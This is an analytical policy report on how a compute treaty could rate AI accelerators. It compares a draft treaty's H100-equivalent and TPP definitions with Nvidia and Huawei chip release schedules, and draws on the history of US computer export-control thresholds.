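# Matching treaty rating procedures to annual AI accelerator release cycles

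## What would a compute treaty rate, and why does timing matter?

An accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 960. Companies need thousands of accelerators to develop a leading AI system, and few factories can make them, so governments have some chance of finding out who owns how many. Some researchers have therefore proposed compute treaties, under which states would limit or report their AI computing power.

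A compute treaty needs a rating for each chip model, because one model may do several times the work of another and a simple chip count would miss the difference. The rating is an official number that fixes how much one chip of that model counts toward a state's limit. Nvidia now releases a new generation of data-centre accelerators every year. If the rating office takes a year or more to rate a model, the fastest chips on the market may run for months without a rating, and nobody will be able to tell exactly how close a state is to its limit.

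### The talks so far

No compute treaty is in force. The United States and China are talking about AI but not about limits on computing power, and such a treaty could hardly work without them.

Earlier talks on AI between the United States and China went badly. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

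The subject came up again in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the U.S. and Chinese governments had just held a dialogue on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and the White House then published a fact sheet on the results. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it included a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added sharing testing methods to the agenda, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident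 channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that China's readout of the meeting did not mention AI chips. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no date or details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the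 talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) concludes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September are not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. It classes them as confidence-building measures, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The guardrails might one day include limits on computing power, but Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and nothing public suggests that either side has proposed such limits. Evidence about ratings therefore has to come from draft treaties, export controls and treaties on other subjects.

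### What a treaty could limit

A treaty could limit the size of a single cluster (a group of chips that sit together or work together). This would make it hard to train a large model in secret. The treaty could also limit a state's installed stock (all the accelerators operating there on a given date), which would restrict what the state could do if it used all its chips for one purpose.

Either limit needs a common unit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, which put very different ships on one scale. A convenient unit for accelerators is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's rating divided by the rating of one Nvidia H100.

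Suppose a treaty allows up to 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored cluster, and a new accelerator is equivalent to 3.8 H100s. Four of the new chips total 15.2, which is within the limit, but a fifth brings the total to 19. Until the chip has a rating, its owner does not know whether buying a fifth would require declaring the cluster, and an inspector who finds five cannot be sure they are a violation.

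A late rating matters more under a stock limit. A state with an allowance of one million H100-equivalents (an invented figure) might install 100,000 of the same new chips. Rated correctly, they would use up 380,000 of the allowance. They would use up only 100,000 if officials counted each chip as one H100, and none if officials left them out until the rating arrived.

### The unit in one draft treaty

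*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement, article by article. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their draft bans AI training runs that take more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². To make these limits enforceable, it also requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can visit.

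The number 16 follows partly from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical. They also chose 16 because few private individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because much smaller clusters are very hard to find. The calculation holds only if other chips are converted correctly into H100s. Sixteen chips that each run four times as fast as an H100 would reach 10²⁴ in about six months, so a treaty that counted each as one H100 would lose most of its safety margin.

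Article II defines the H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100 in its SXM version (a form made for servers). It puts that capacity at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a measure from American export controls, and the draft gives this formula for it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS (non-sparse) × bit length

When a chip trains an AI model, most of its work is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate, and MacTOPS is the number of trillions of them per second. Each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. "Non-sparse" (or "dense") excludes a shortcut by which some chips skip zeros, so a doubled speed advertised on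 the basis of that shortcut does not count. The H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives 15,824.

The same number also appears in the draft as the speed of a full 16-chip cluster, in trillions of operations per second. The two figures match by coincidence, because a single chip's speed is multiplied by 16 bits in one case and by 16 chips in the other. The TPP of the whole cluster is 253,184.

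Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The training times above imply that an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is nearly the same at both lengths. On other chips, the two results can differ. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits would be worth 0.51 H100s by its 16-bit speed, but 1.01 by its 8-bit TPP of 16,000. Thirty of these chips would fall just under the draft's cluster limit on the 16-bit figure and come to almost twice the limit on the 8-bit one. The American export measure uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. Article II joins its two definitions with "or" and does not say which applies when they give different results.

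The origin of TPP could also cause trouble. The unit comes from the export rules that Chinese negotiators came to the meeting in Switzerland to complain about, so they may well object to it. An argument over the unit would delay every rating that depends on it.

The draft tests memory as well as speed. A cluster also crosses the limit if its accelerators together hold more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Five new chips with 300 gigabytes each would cross on memory alone, whatever their TPP. The memory test would catch some clusters of new chips before anyone had agreed on a rating, but it would not help officials add up a national stock.

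Under Article III, a technical body led by a Director-General proposes changes to these definitions. Above it is an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and either country can veto the technical body's recommendations. The article sets no deadline for this process. Where delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of the H100-equivalent. Such a change stands for thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval.

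That omission matters little for most new chips, because they normally require only new inputs to the same formula. The definition needs revising when the formula itself stops fitting, for instance because makers adopt a number format that its drafters did not foresee. The Director-General could respond to such a chip by cutting the cluster size from 16 to 8 for thirty days, but this would also cover everyone who owns a dozen ordinary H100s. For everyday use, the more serious gap is in Article II, which provides a formula and a reference chip without naming anyone to certify a new model's operations per second.

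### Calculating a rating or measuring one

The draft's TPP is a computed rating. An official multiplies the maker's declared speed by the bit length, which can be done in an afternoon without inspecting the chip. The method depends on the maker declaring the speed honestly. It also rates a chip by its theoretical peak, which real programs do not reach. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s achieve half their peak in a training run, and they describe their assumptions as realistic but optimistic.

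A measured rating comes from running an agreed test on actual chips. This catches false declarations and comes closer to what owners can do with the hardware. It is also slower, because the rating office has to obtain chips and the parties have to agree on the test program, the power settings and how much the maker's engineers may tune the chip beforehand. Software for a new chip tends to improve after release, so an early test may rate the chip too low.

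The choice of method can change a chip's rating as well as how quickly it is rated. A chip with a computed TPP of 60,000 rates as 3.8 H100-equivalents. If it sustains 40% of its peak in the test while the H100 sustains 50%, its measured rating is only 3.0, and an owner could keep five of them in an unmonitored cluster instead of four. A treaty has to use the same method for the H100 and the new chip, because dividing the new chip's measured speed by the H100's theoretical peak would make every new model look weaker than it is.

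A treaty could also let officials give a chip a provisional rating, which they would calculate from its declared specifications and correct after testing the chip.

### From announcement to rating

A new accelerator is typically released in stages. The maker first announces it and publishes specifications. If these include the dense speed at each bit length, anyone can compute a TPP. The maker then sends samples, which are early chips, to selected customers. It could also send them to a test laboratory, though it may still adjust clock speeds or power limits. At the first production shipment, finished chips leave for customers and begin to do work that a treaty would be meant to count. Shipments in large volume follow. The rating may take effect at any point in this sequence, including before the first production shipment, or long after volume shipments begin.

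Three lengths of time describe how the rating fits into the sequence:

- Procedure length is the time from the opening of a rating file to the day the rating takes effect.
- Announcement lead is the time from the first public specification of a chip to its first production shipment.
- Unrated period is the time from the first production shipment to the day the rating takes effect.

If the office opens its file on the day of the announcement, the three are related by a subtraction:

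unrated period = procedure length − announcement lead

The date an office opens its file can matter as much as how fast it works. When the lead is longer than the procedure, the chip is never unrated. With a lead of six months, for illustration, a four-month procedure would finish two months before the first chip shipped. A twelve-month procedure would leave the chip unrated for six months, and any delay in opening the file would add to that. If the office insists on testing finished production chips, and so opens its file at the first production shipment, the same twelve-month procedure would leave the chip unrated for twelve months.

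Just after a chip's first production shipment, a missing rating leaves little computing power uncounted because few of the chips are in use. The same delay leaves far more uncounted once the chip ships in volume.

Other parts of a treaty may have much shorter deadlines. The MIRI draft requires each state to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips. A chip that went unrated for a year would appear in about four register updates without an agreed value. Since the register records the type and quantity of chips, officials could add the value later, but under a stock limit they might discover that a state had been over its allowance for most of the year.

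If a new generation of AI accelerators ships every year, and each generation's rating takes effect a year or more after it ships, the newest chips in use will always be unrated. By the time one generation's rating takes effect, the next generation is already shipping.

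## How quickly do new accelerators arrive?

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI accelerators, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival, both plan to release one generation of chips a year. Both publish roadmaps listing the chips they intend to sell and when. A rating office could plan its work from these roadmaps, but only loosely, because the dates move both earlier and later and a generation often contains more than one chip.

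### Nvidia's schedule

Nvidia published roadmaps regularly in the 2010s, stopped for a few years, and resumed as demand for AI hardware took off, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. The first sign of a yearly cycle came in an October 2023 investor presentation, which listed 2025 products under names such as X100 and GX200. Nvidia later sold these products as Blackwell. In June 2024 Jensen Huang, then chief executive, extended the roadmap to 2027 and named Rubin as Blackwell's successor. In March 2025 he extended it to 2028.

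Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached customers in quantity around the start of 2025, and an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, followed in the second half of that year. Rubin came in 2026. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

Nvidia introduces a new architecture every couple of years and updates it in the year between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The updates can be large. The Next Platform gives Blackwell's speed on 4-bit numbers as 10 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) and Blackwell Ultra's as 15. If both are dense figures, the TPP rises from 40,000 to 60,000, or from 2.5 H100-equivalents to 3.8. An office that rated only new architectures, and gave Blackwell Ultra the Blackwell rating, would understate Blackwell Ultra's computing power by a third.

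Rubin has the best-documented path from announcement to shipment. Nvidia published its main figures in March 2025, confirmed production in January 2026 and began sending out samples in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Rubin chips with their processors, had shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, called the three months to 25 October Rubin's "first quarter of production shipments". HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) put the start of shipping in August, about 17 months after the announcement. A test laboratory that received a February sample would have had it for about six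 months before production shipments began.

Huang told reporters in Japan that July 2026 reports of a Rubin delay were "not true". The shipments support his denial, since Nvidia had promised Rubin for the second half of the year.

The reports about Rubin Ultra are harder to settle. Nvidia designed a new cabinet called Kyber to hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips, twice as many as its current one. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claimed in July that Kyber would slip by more than twelve months, to 2028, because a large circuit board inside it was hard to manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reports that Nvidia answered "Our roadmap is intact" without giving details, and notes that Nvidia might have meant either the original schedule or a revised one. Kress said in November that the roadmap was "on track" but did not mention Kyber. Nvidia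 has not confirmed the delay or given a date that would rule it out.

A late cabinet matters little to a rating office, because the rating applies to the chip and Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in its existing cabinets in 2027. A redesign of the chip would matter more, and Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia had dropped a Rubin Ultra with four dies (pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in favour of one with two, which would halve the computing power of each chip.

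Sometimes a chip disappears from a vendor's roadmap. In September 2025 Nvidia unveiled Rubin CPX, an accelerator for very long inputs, and customers expected it at the end of 2026. Six months later it was missing from the roadmap. The Next Platform says it may be too early to rule the chip out, but an office that started rating it at the announcement could have spent those six months on a chip that will never be installed.

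### Huawei's schedule

Huawei presents its roadmap at a conference in Shanghai each September. In the 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, listed four Ascend chips. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. Xu promised "a 1-year release cycle" with computing power doubling each time, and Huawei repeated the yearly schedule in September 2026.

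The letters after the number show what each chip is for. The PR chip is for recommendation systems and "prefill", the stage in which an AI model reads its input. The DT chip is for training and "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer.

In September 2026 another rotating chairman, David Wang, revised the dates. Huawei had split the 960 into two chips, the 960DT and the 960PR. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the 960DT was now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier. Wang put the 970 in 2028, without naming a quarter, and added the 980 for 2029.

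A chip that arrives early is a bigger problem for a rating office than one that arrives late. Under Huawei's 2025 roadmap, a rating that took effect at the start of October 2027 would have been just in time for the 960. Under the revised roadmap, the same rating would come six to nine months after the 960DT. Huawei gave four to six months' notice of the change, which is less time than some official procedures need to get started.

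It is also unclear exactly what Huawei promises for those quarters. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the speech, says the chips will be "ready" (就绪). A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), says Huawei will "launch" them. A chip can be ready before customers receive any, so the first production shipments may come somewhat later than the roadmap suggests.

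### Has the 950DT shipped?

Huawei's Ascend 950DT arrived ahead of its original date. On 5 June 2026 Huawei said the chip would reach its cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) that it arrived there in August. In September Huawei and the Shanghai arm of China Telecom opened a cluster with room for 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

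Another cluster began operating in the southern city of Shantou on 13 November. A local company, Guangdong Tianyima, paid for it and runs it, with equipment from Huawei, according to IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用*, which cites the city government. This is good evidence that outside customers have the 950DT, not only Huawei. On 30 November Huawei Cloud began selling overseas customers access to Ascend 950 clusters, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

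How many have shipped is much less certain, partly because Huawei's own leaders have given different accounts. The company sells the chips mainly in SuperPoDs, systems that link hundreds or thousands of accelerators to work as one computer. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), the English release on Wang's speech of 17 September, describes the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as "seeing large-scale commercial use". In 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), an interview with reporters at the same conference, Xu said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing and that he expected volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

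The systems already in commercial use might contain the 950PR instead, but in 2025 Xu described the Atlas 950 as a 950DT machine. Tom's Hardware could not work out which systems Wang meant either, and noted that the one Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 accelerator cards, compared with an advertised maximum of 8,192. Xu's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and less flattering to his company. According to that account, the 950DT has been in use since August, but in modest numbers.

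Demand has far exceeded supply. 聯合新聞網 reports that some companies that ordered the 950DT in October and November must wait until the second half of 2027. By then the 960DT should have been ready for at least a quarter. Old models therefore keep shipping after their successors appear, so a late rating still applies to many of a model's chips.

The August date also shows why "first production shipment" has to include the day a maker installs finished chips in its own data centres. Huawei put its early 950DTs into its own cloud, where customers could use them without anyone buying a chip. Google does much the same with the accelerators it designs. A treaty that counted time from the first sale would start counting too late for both companies.

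### How much notice do the makers give?

The table below gives announcement leads for the chips on the two current roadmaps. Each lead starts when the maker first announced the speed figures it still uses. The 960PR's lead therefore starts in September 2026, when Huawei doubled the chip's 4-bit speed. The 960DT's lead starts a year earlier because it keeps the figures Huawei gave then for the 960. Where a maker has named only a quarter or a year, the lead is a range.

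| Chip | First specification | Date planned then | Latest date | Announcement lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | September 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q1 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Ascend 950DT | September 2025 | Q4 2026 | August 2026 | about 11 months |
| Rubin | March 2025 | second half of 2026 | August 2026 | about 17 months |
| Ascend 960DT | September 2025 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 (planned) | 16–18 months |
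| Ascend 960PR | September 2026 | Q3 2027 | Q3 2027 (planned) | 10–12 months |
| Rubin Ultra | March 2026 or earlier | 2027 | 2027 (planned) | at least 10–21 months |
| Ascend 970 | September 2026 | 2028 | 2028 (planned) | 16–27 months |
| Ascend 980 | September 2026 | 2029 | 2029 (planned) | 28–39 months |

Among the chips that have reached the market, the time from announcement to shipment ranged from four to six months for the 950PR to about 17 months for Rubin. The 950PR's figure is the least certain because it relies on Huawei's target date. Xu confirmed in September 2026 that the chip had gone on sale first and in limited quantity, but he did not say in which month. A twelve-month procedure that began on the day each chip was announced would have finished about five months before Rubin shipped, and six to eight months after the 950PR did.

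The long leads in the lower half of the table are less reliable than the short ones. Huawei marks its figures for the 980 as preliminary. If Nvidia has redesigned Rubin Ultra, the chip's lead will be counted from the day Nvidia publishes new figures, and may be a few months.

Feynman has no row because Nvidia has announced its release year but not its speed. The chip will use stacked dies and custom memory, but nobody can compute a TPP from that. Rubin was in the same position for nine months, from June 2024, when Huang named it, to March 2025. With only a roadmap listing, an office can reserve staff for a chip but do little else.

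The table also shows that work would reach the office in batches. Huawei gave figures for the 960DT, 960PR, 970 and 980 on a single day, and Nvidia makes most of its announcements at its March conference. An office with a fixed staff would be busiest in spring and autumn. It should rate the chip with the shortest lead time first, regardless of the order in which the files arrived.

### How many models come out in a year?

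Nvidia and Huawei together require more than two ratings a year, even though each releases one generation a year. In 2026, Nvidia's roadmap had Rubin and the LP30, an accelerator from its Groq line that runs finished models at high speed. Huawei added the 950PR and the 950DT, for a total of four. The two companies plan another four for 2027: Rubin Ultra, the Groq LP35, the 960DT and the 960PR. For 2028 they have so far named Feynman, the LP40 and the 970, and The Next Platform thinks a "Feynman Ultra" is also likely.

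The Groq chips show why an office could not leave minor products unrated. A cabinet of 256 LP30s delivers 315 petaflops on 8-bit numbers. If that is a dense figure, each chip has a TPP of about 9,800, or 0.62 H100-equivalents, and the cabinet totals 159 H100-equivalents, ten times the cluster limit in the MIRI draft. The cabinet has only 128 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of the draft's memory limit, because the LP30 relies on small amounts of very fast memory. The memory test would therefore miss this cabinet, although it would catch a cluster of unrated Rubins.

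Other companies add to the number of new accelerators. Google has two current designs, the TPU 8i and the TPU 8t, and AMD plans an Instinct MI500 series for its 2027–2028 systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. In China, Iluvatar CoreX has published test results for its Tiangai 300. Headlines in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026) name T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, as a competitor to Nvidia in China.

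No official count of new models exists, so the total is a rough estimate. If Google, AMD and Amazon each release one or two models a year, and Chinese makers other than Huawei release three to five between them, then with the four from Nvidia and Huawei the total is 10 to 15 a year, or roughly one a month. This estimate leaves out start-ups and the chips that other cloud companies design for themselves, so it is more likely too low than too high.

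The number of models determines how many files the office has open at any time:

open files = new models per year × procedure length in years

With 12 new models a year and a twelve-month procedure, the office would have 12 files open on an average day. A three-month procedure would cut that to three. The longer procedure would make the treaty's members wait, and it would also require the office to track a dozen unfinished cases at once. Each case has its own samples, disputes and correspondence, so the load would probably slow the office down further.

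If makers sold every model in two physical forms and one reduced-speed version, and each variant needed its own file, the 10 to 15 models would need 30 to 45 files. Whether variants need their own files depends on what the treaty treats as a new chip.

### What counts as a new chip?

Giving accelerators a new rating only when the die is new would underrate chips already announced. In Nvidia's plan of March 2026, Rubin Ultra had four Rubin dies in one package (the unit that customers buy and install as one chip) instead of two, and twice the speed. Under a new-die rule, it would have kept Rubin's rating and counted for half of its real computing power.

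The 950PR and 950DT also share a die, and in their case a single rating might be enough. Both run at 1 petaflop on 8-bit numbers and 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, which gives them a TPP of 8,000, or 0.51 H100-equivalents. They differ mainly in memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes and reads from it at 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and reads at 4.0 terabytes per second. With a computed rating, the office could copy the value from one chip to the other in minutes. A measured rating would require a second test, since the faster memory could let the 950DT achieve substantially more of its theoretical speed. The two chips would also have different cluster limits under the MIRI draft, whose memory ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes allows ten 950PRs without monitoring but only eight 950DTs.

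PR and DT versions can't always share a rating. In the next generation, the 960DT and 960PR both run at 2 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, but on 4-bit numbers the 960DT reaches 4 petaflops and the 960PR reaches 8. Their TPPs are therefore 16,000 and 32,000. A rule that gave the whole 960 family the 960DT's rating would count each 960PR at half its actual TPP.

Product names can cause miscounts even when nobody intends to mislead. For a while Nvidia called its Rubin cabinet NVL144, after the 144 dies in its 72 packages. It has since used the same name for Kyber, which is to hold 144 packages. In his 2025 speech Xu claimed that a Huawei SuperPoD with 8,192 chips would have 56.8 times as many accelerators as Nvidia's NVL144. That is correct only if each Rubin die counts as an accelerator; if each package counts as one, the ratio is about 114. An inspector who applied a per-package rating to a register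 that listed dies would double the estimate of a country's stock.

Makers sell slower versions of their chips to make use of dies with defects, and Nvidia made some, such as the H20, to fit American export limits. If the office gave a slower version the full-speed rating, its owners would use up part of their allowance on computing power they do not have. To give it a lower rating, the office would need to know how the maker had slowed the chip. The maker may later be able to lift a limit set in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, but cannot restore circuits that the factory has permanently disabled.

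Firmware updates can also change the performance of a chip that already has a rating. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators that each count as 3.8 H100s, and the maker issues an update that makes them run 10% faster. The country gains the equivalent of 38,000 H100s without buying, moving or declaring anything. There is no shipment date to count from and there may be no announcement, so the usual lead time is zero.

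A workable rule would define a new model by the quantities that go into the rating, not by its die or name. The maker would declare a new model whenever the speed at any bit length or the amount of memory changed, whether the cause was a new die, a different package or a firmware update. The treaty could exempt changes of less than, say, 5% to avoid many trivial files. The office would have to measure that 5% from the value it last rated, not from the previous version, because five successive improvements of 4%, each exempt on its own, would add up to 22%. A treaty with measured ratings would also need to count changes in memory speed, which would mean more chips to test.

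## How long have governments taken to re-rate computers and chips?

No government has rated a chip for a compute treaty, so the closest record comes from export controls. Since the 1990s the United States has used official performance numbers to decide which computers and chips need a licence for sale to countries such as China. The government sets the licensing threshold and the formula in its regulations, and the maker uses that formula to calculate the product's number. This calculation is short, but the government has taken from five weeks to eight years to change a threshold or a formula.

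### Computers in the 1990s

The first of these numbers was composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula took the speed a processor could reach in theory and adjusted it for the length of the numbers it worked on:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the rate in millions of operations per second, and WL is the word length, an older name for bit length. In MTOPS, a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. TPP counts a 16-bit operation as only a quarter of a 64-bit one. A processor that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation would therefore score twice as high in MTOPS at 16 bits as at 64 bits, but its TPP would be the same at both lengths.

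A second step added up the performance of a machine's processors, discounting each one after the first. In *Export Controls* (1999), the US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) reported manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III Xeon and 8,983 for a computer with eight of them, seven times as much.

The government raised the thresholds seven times between 1993 and January 2002, by a total factor of nearly a thousand. The table shows the last six levels for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. GAO followed the changes in two more reports with the same main title, *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

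| Announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Increase | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 12 months |

During the 42 months before July 1999, ordinary processors caught up with the controls, which required military buyers in these countries to get a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. By October 1999, a single desktop chip could reach 2,130 MTOPS (AMD Athlon) or 2,469 MTOPS (Motorola G4).

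The low threshold also meant that officials had many sales to review. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and the reviewing departments had ten days to object under the U.S. Code. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 such computers. GAO estimated that 141 of them, or 3.4%, may have been going to military or other sensitive users.

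### The waiting period

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, slowed these changes further. It required the President to send Congress a report justifying each increase and then wait while Congress reviewed the decision. Congress had 180 days to do so, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-596*.

The wait applied to the notification threshold, so the two thresholds moved at different times. In July 1999 the President raised the licence threshold for civilian buyers with immediate effect, but exporters had to keep notifying the government of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, when the notification threshold rose to 6,500. The same thing happened after the August 2000 announcement. The notification threshold was due to reach 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001, but by then the President had announced a licence threshold three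 times as high.

In the defence act for fiscal 2001, Congress cut the wait for new thresholds from 180 days to 60, according to the University of North Carolina's *Computer Export Controls*. The longer wait had made little sense because thresholds lasted five or six months. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one that scored 6,100 that autumn.

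### Thresholds based on forecasts

Officials tried to keep up by setting thresholds for computers that did not exist yet. The July 1999 threshold of 12,300 MTOPS was just above the 12,251 that Intel's next eight-processor machines were expected to reach a year later. The August 2000 threshold of 28,000 allowed for a 26,000-MTOPS machine expected in early 2001.

In January 2002, the President's report justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. The forecast was wrong. GAO asked all ten companies and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a computer and some of the others had no plans to. The forecast had come from the industry, whose trade coalition had asked for a higher threshold in August 2001. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to assess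 it independently.

The State Department defended the higher threshold on different grounds, arguing that the controls no longer worked because buyers could link small computers into a powerful cluster. GAO had itself reported in 2000 that clusters of freely available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. But the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer, and the laboratories that ran clusters said they were harder to operate than to build.

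Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested basing thresholds on sales. Every six months, or when a company petitioned, the Commerce Secretary would have had 30 days to determine which US processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The threshold would then have been a multiple of the speed of one such processor. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep to the timetable. The plan's fixed deadline would be useful in a treaty, but waiting for mass production means chips would always ship before they were rated.

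### Eight years to replace a formula

Changing the formula took much longer than changing a threshold. In December 1997 officials, companies and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices to examine MTOPS. They found that the performance of delivered computers could differ from their calculated MTOPS value by a factor of two, and expected the gap to grow. The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006.

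Replacing it was hard partly because the alternatives also had faults. Counting processors would have been simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. The Linpack test measured real speed, but its results varied with the operating system. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on a test and that designers could get around any test the government chose.

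The law was also an obstacle. In July 2002 the Commerce Secretary wrote to GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in statute. The government was reviewing alternatives, but Defense officials told GAO that the review had no deadline or formal terms of reference.

The work sped up once the departments began a full assessment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, gives the dates in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Defense and Energy departments carried out the assessment in 2004. The United States proposed a new threshold to its partners in April 2005, and they agreed in December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later, on 24 April.

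| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault, no formal assessment | December 1997 to 2004 | 6 to 7 years |
| Assessment and proposal | 2004 to April 2005 | 4 to 16 months |
| Agreement among partner states | April to December 2005 | 8 months |
| Change in American rules | December 2005 to April 2006 | 4 to 5 months |

Only the second stage was mainly technical work, and it took at most about a sixth of the total time. The table slightly understates the work done in the first stage, when some officials were already studying alternatives, but nothing obliged them to choose one.

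The new formula, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit operations. It multiplied the speed of vector processors, which specialised supercomputers used, by 0.9 and the speed of all other processors by 0.3. Computers needed a licence above 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which equalled 2.5 trillion operations per second for an ordinary machine and 0.83 trillion for a vector machine.

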